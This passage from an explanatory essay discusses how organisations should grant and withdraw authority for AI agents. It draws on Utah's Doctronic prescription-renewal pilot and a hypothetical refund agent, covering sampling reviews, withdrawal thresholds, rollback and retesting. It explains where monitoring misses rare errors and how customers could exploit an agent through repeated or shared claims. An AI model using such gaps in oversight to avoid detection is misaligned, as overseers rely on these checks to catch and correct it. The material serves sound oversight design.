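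A day later, the state refused the board's demand for immediate suspension. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic* (2026) points out that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician was still approving every renewal. It also invites the board to examine the pilot's data and help assess future proposals. The reply answers the demand for suspension well, but it doesn't answer the board's deeper objection about what happens once physicians stop approving each renewal.

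The American College of Physicians (2026) took up that objection in June, arguing that agreement with physicians doesn't by itself establish that the system is safe to use independently. It asked for independent, peer-reviewed evidence on whether the AI misses significant problems, contributes to medication errors or treats some groups of patients worse.

The pilot did change under criticism. The state's slides list outside validation of the reported data, clearer terms on liability and better access to patients' health records. The company removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a headache drug, from the list. In a memo of 6 May, the Utah Office of AI Policy (2026) also proposed different conditions for different drugs:

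- **Blood thinners:** questions about bleeding before every renewal, with any worrying answer going to a physician, and a physician visit at about day 90.
- **Prednisone for chronic conditions:** a physician visit at day 60 and every three months afterwards.
- **Chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug:** a blood test on file within 30 days of the first renewal, and a physician visit at day 90.

This approach grants authority by type of action, with stricter checks where a mistaken renewal could do more harm. The memo is less convincing on health records. It recommends encouraging patients to share their records but not requiring it, partly because a physician reviews every renewal in phase 1. Physicians no longer review every renewal in phase 2, when missing information would matter more.

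Perrone reported in July 2026 that physicians were still reviewing every renewal and that Doctronic expected to move to full automation soon. The agreement ran until October 2026, and according to the state's FAQ, any continuation would be a new decision for the office. The state has started an independent evaluation. Until its results are public, the case for phase 2 rests on reviews by the company's own physicians.

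### Acting in small steps

Approval should begin with a small live release. The shop might let the agent make small refunds in one in 20 eligible cases, chosen at random, with a limit of €300 a day and an hour's delay before each payment. The limit caps the loss if the agent fails in an unforeseen way, and the delay gives a clerk time to cancel a payment. Random selection also lets the shop compare the agent's cases with the clerks' on complaints and repeat contacts.

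Clerks should keep deciding a random share of eligible cases even after the agent takes over most of the work. Otherwise, once the agent acts alone, there are no expert decisions to compare with its own. Deciding these cases also keeps the clerks in practice in case the shop has to give the work back to them.

Sampling the agent's completed cases is useful but catches rare errors slowly. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 cases a month and makes a severe error in one out of 1,000. Reviewing 5% of its cases, the lower end of Utah's plan for phase 3, would have about a 60% chance of missing all ten severe errors in a month. On average, the agent would make about 20 severe errors over two months before reviewers found one. Software should therefore check simple facts, such as the recipient and the amount, on every case. Reviewers can then use the sample to look for mistakes that take judgement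 to detect.

### When to withdraw authority

The shop should write down the conditions for withdrawing authority before the agent starts, when nobody yet depends on the time it saves. A single severe error may be enough. In Utah's newer pilots, a severe adverse event must be reported to regulators within 24 hours, and every case then returns to human review. A refund desk could withdraw authority only for the type of action that failed, unless the cause might affect other types.

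The threshold for ordinary errors should allow for chance. Suppose adjudicators review 200 random cases a month, and the agent normally makes a mistake in 5% of them. If the shop withdraws authority whenever they find 20 or more mistakes in a month, it will do so by chance in fewer than one month in 200. If the true error rate rises to 12%, the rule has a better than 80% chance of catching the rise in the first month.

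*Testing, evaluation, and validation frameworks*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, recommends returning to an earlier version automatically when such a threshold is crossed. It also warns that teams often write a procedure for this but never rehearse it, then discover during an incident that files or permissions are missing. Returning to an earlier version may not help if the fault is in a tool or the policy, so the shop should also rehearse sending the whole queue to the clerks and see how long customers wait.

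### What to retest after a change

Evidence from a shadow test applies to one agent, with particular tools, under a particular policy and on a particular mix of cases. When one of these changes, the shop has to decide how much of the evidence still holds:

| Change | Example | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier replaces the model behind the agent | Every type of action |
| Tools | The order system starts to list prices without tax | Every action that uses those prices |
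| Policy | The limit for returns rises from 30 to 60 days | Every case that the clause affects |
| Mix of cases | The shop starts to sell furniture | The new kind of case, with the overall figures recalculated for the new mix |

The shop can start quickly by replaying past cases, especially those that earlier versions got wrong. It can then run the new version in shadow mode while the old one handles live cases, as AWS recommends for every significant release. Comparing the two versions shows where they behave differently, but the shop still needs the clerks' share of cases to find out whether the new version is better.

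Small adjustments can also have large effects. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals after seeing how many escalations physicians considered too cautious. The state was less hurried and welcomed caution in a new system. A version tuned to approve more may renew some prescriptions that the tested version would have escalated, and the earlier results provide the least evidence about those cases. The new version should therefore go back to phase 1, at least for requests that the two versions handle differently.

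The same applies when an organisation extends the agent's work. TechTarget quotes Michelle Mello of Stanford warning of "scope creep", in which a company makes significant changes to an approved tool with less scrutiny than it first received. Doctronic already hopes to add drugs to its list. A good record on blood-pressure pills is poor evidence of how the agent will handle injections, so each new group of drugs needs its own test.

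### What only live action reveals

In a shadow test, customers deal with clerks, so their messages show how people behave towards clerks. Once the agent makes the decisions, some customers will learn which claims it approves. If it accepts "arrived broken" without a photograph, people may share the phrase online, and false claims that were once rare could become common. The shop's losses might then rise even if the agent's error rate on each kind of claim stays the same.

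Dishonest customers can also retry more easily with an agent. Suppose it approves a certain kind of false claim only 2% of the time. If someone submits the claim 50 times with different wording, and each attempt is independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be approved. A shadow test would probably record one attempt, since few people would argue with a clerk 50 times. Testers can look for such weaknesses before release by attacking the agent themselves. In Utah, an outside team did this and found potential vulnerabilities, though the state concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

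Honest customers change their behaviour too. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use was "off the charts", with many patients returning almost immediately to renew a second or third prescription. The service may just be convenient. But Managed Healthcare Executive's *Doctronic's AI for prescription renewals gets OK from Utah, stirs some debate* (2026) reports that the original prescriber may not know about the AI's renewal, because Doctronic leaves it to patients to tell them. Some patients might therefore see their own doctors less often, and a condition that a routine appointment would have caught could go unnoticed.

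Reviewing individual renewals can't detect this effect, because each one may be reasonable given the patient's answers. The state would have to follow patients over time and compare them with similar patients who renew in the usual way, looking at how often they see a doctor, how regularly they take their medicine and how often they need hospital care. A refund desk can run a smaller comparison by randomly assigning customers, rather than individual cases, to the agent or the clerks for several months. It can then see whether the agent's customers start to make more claims.
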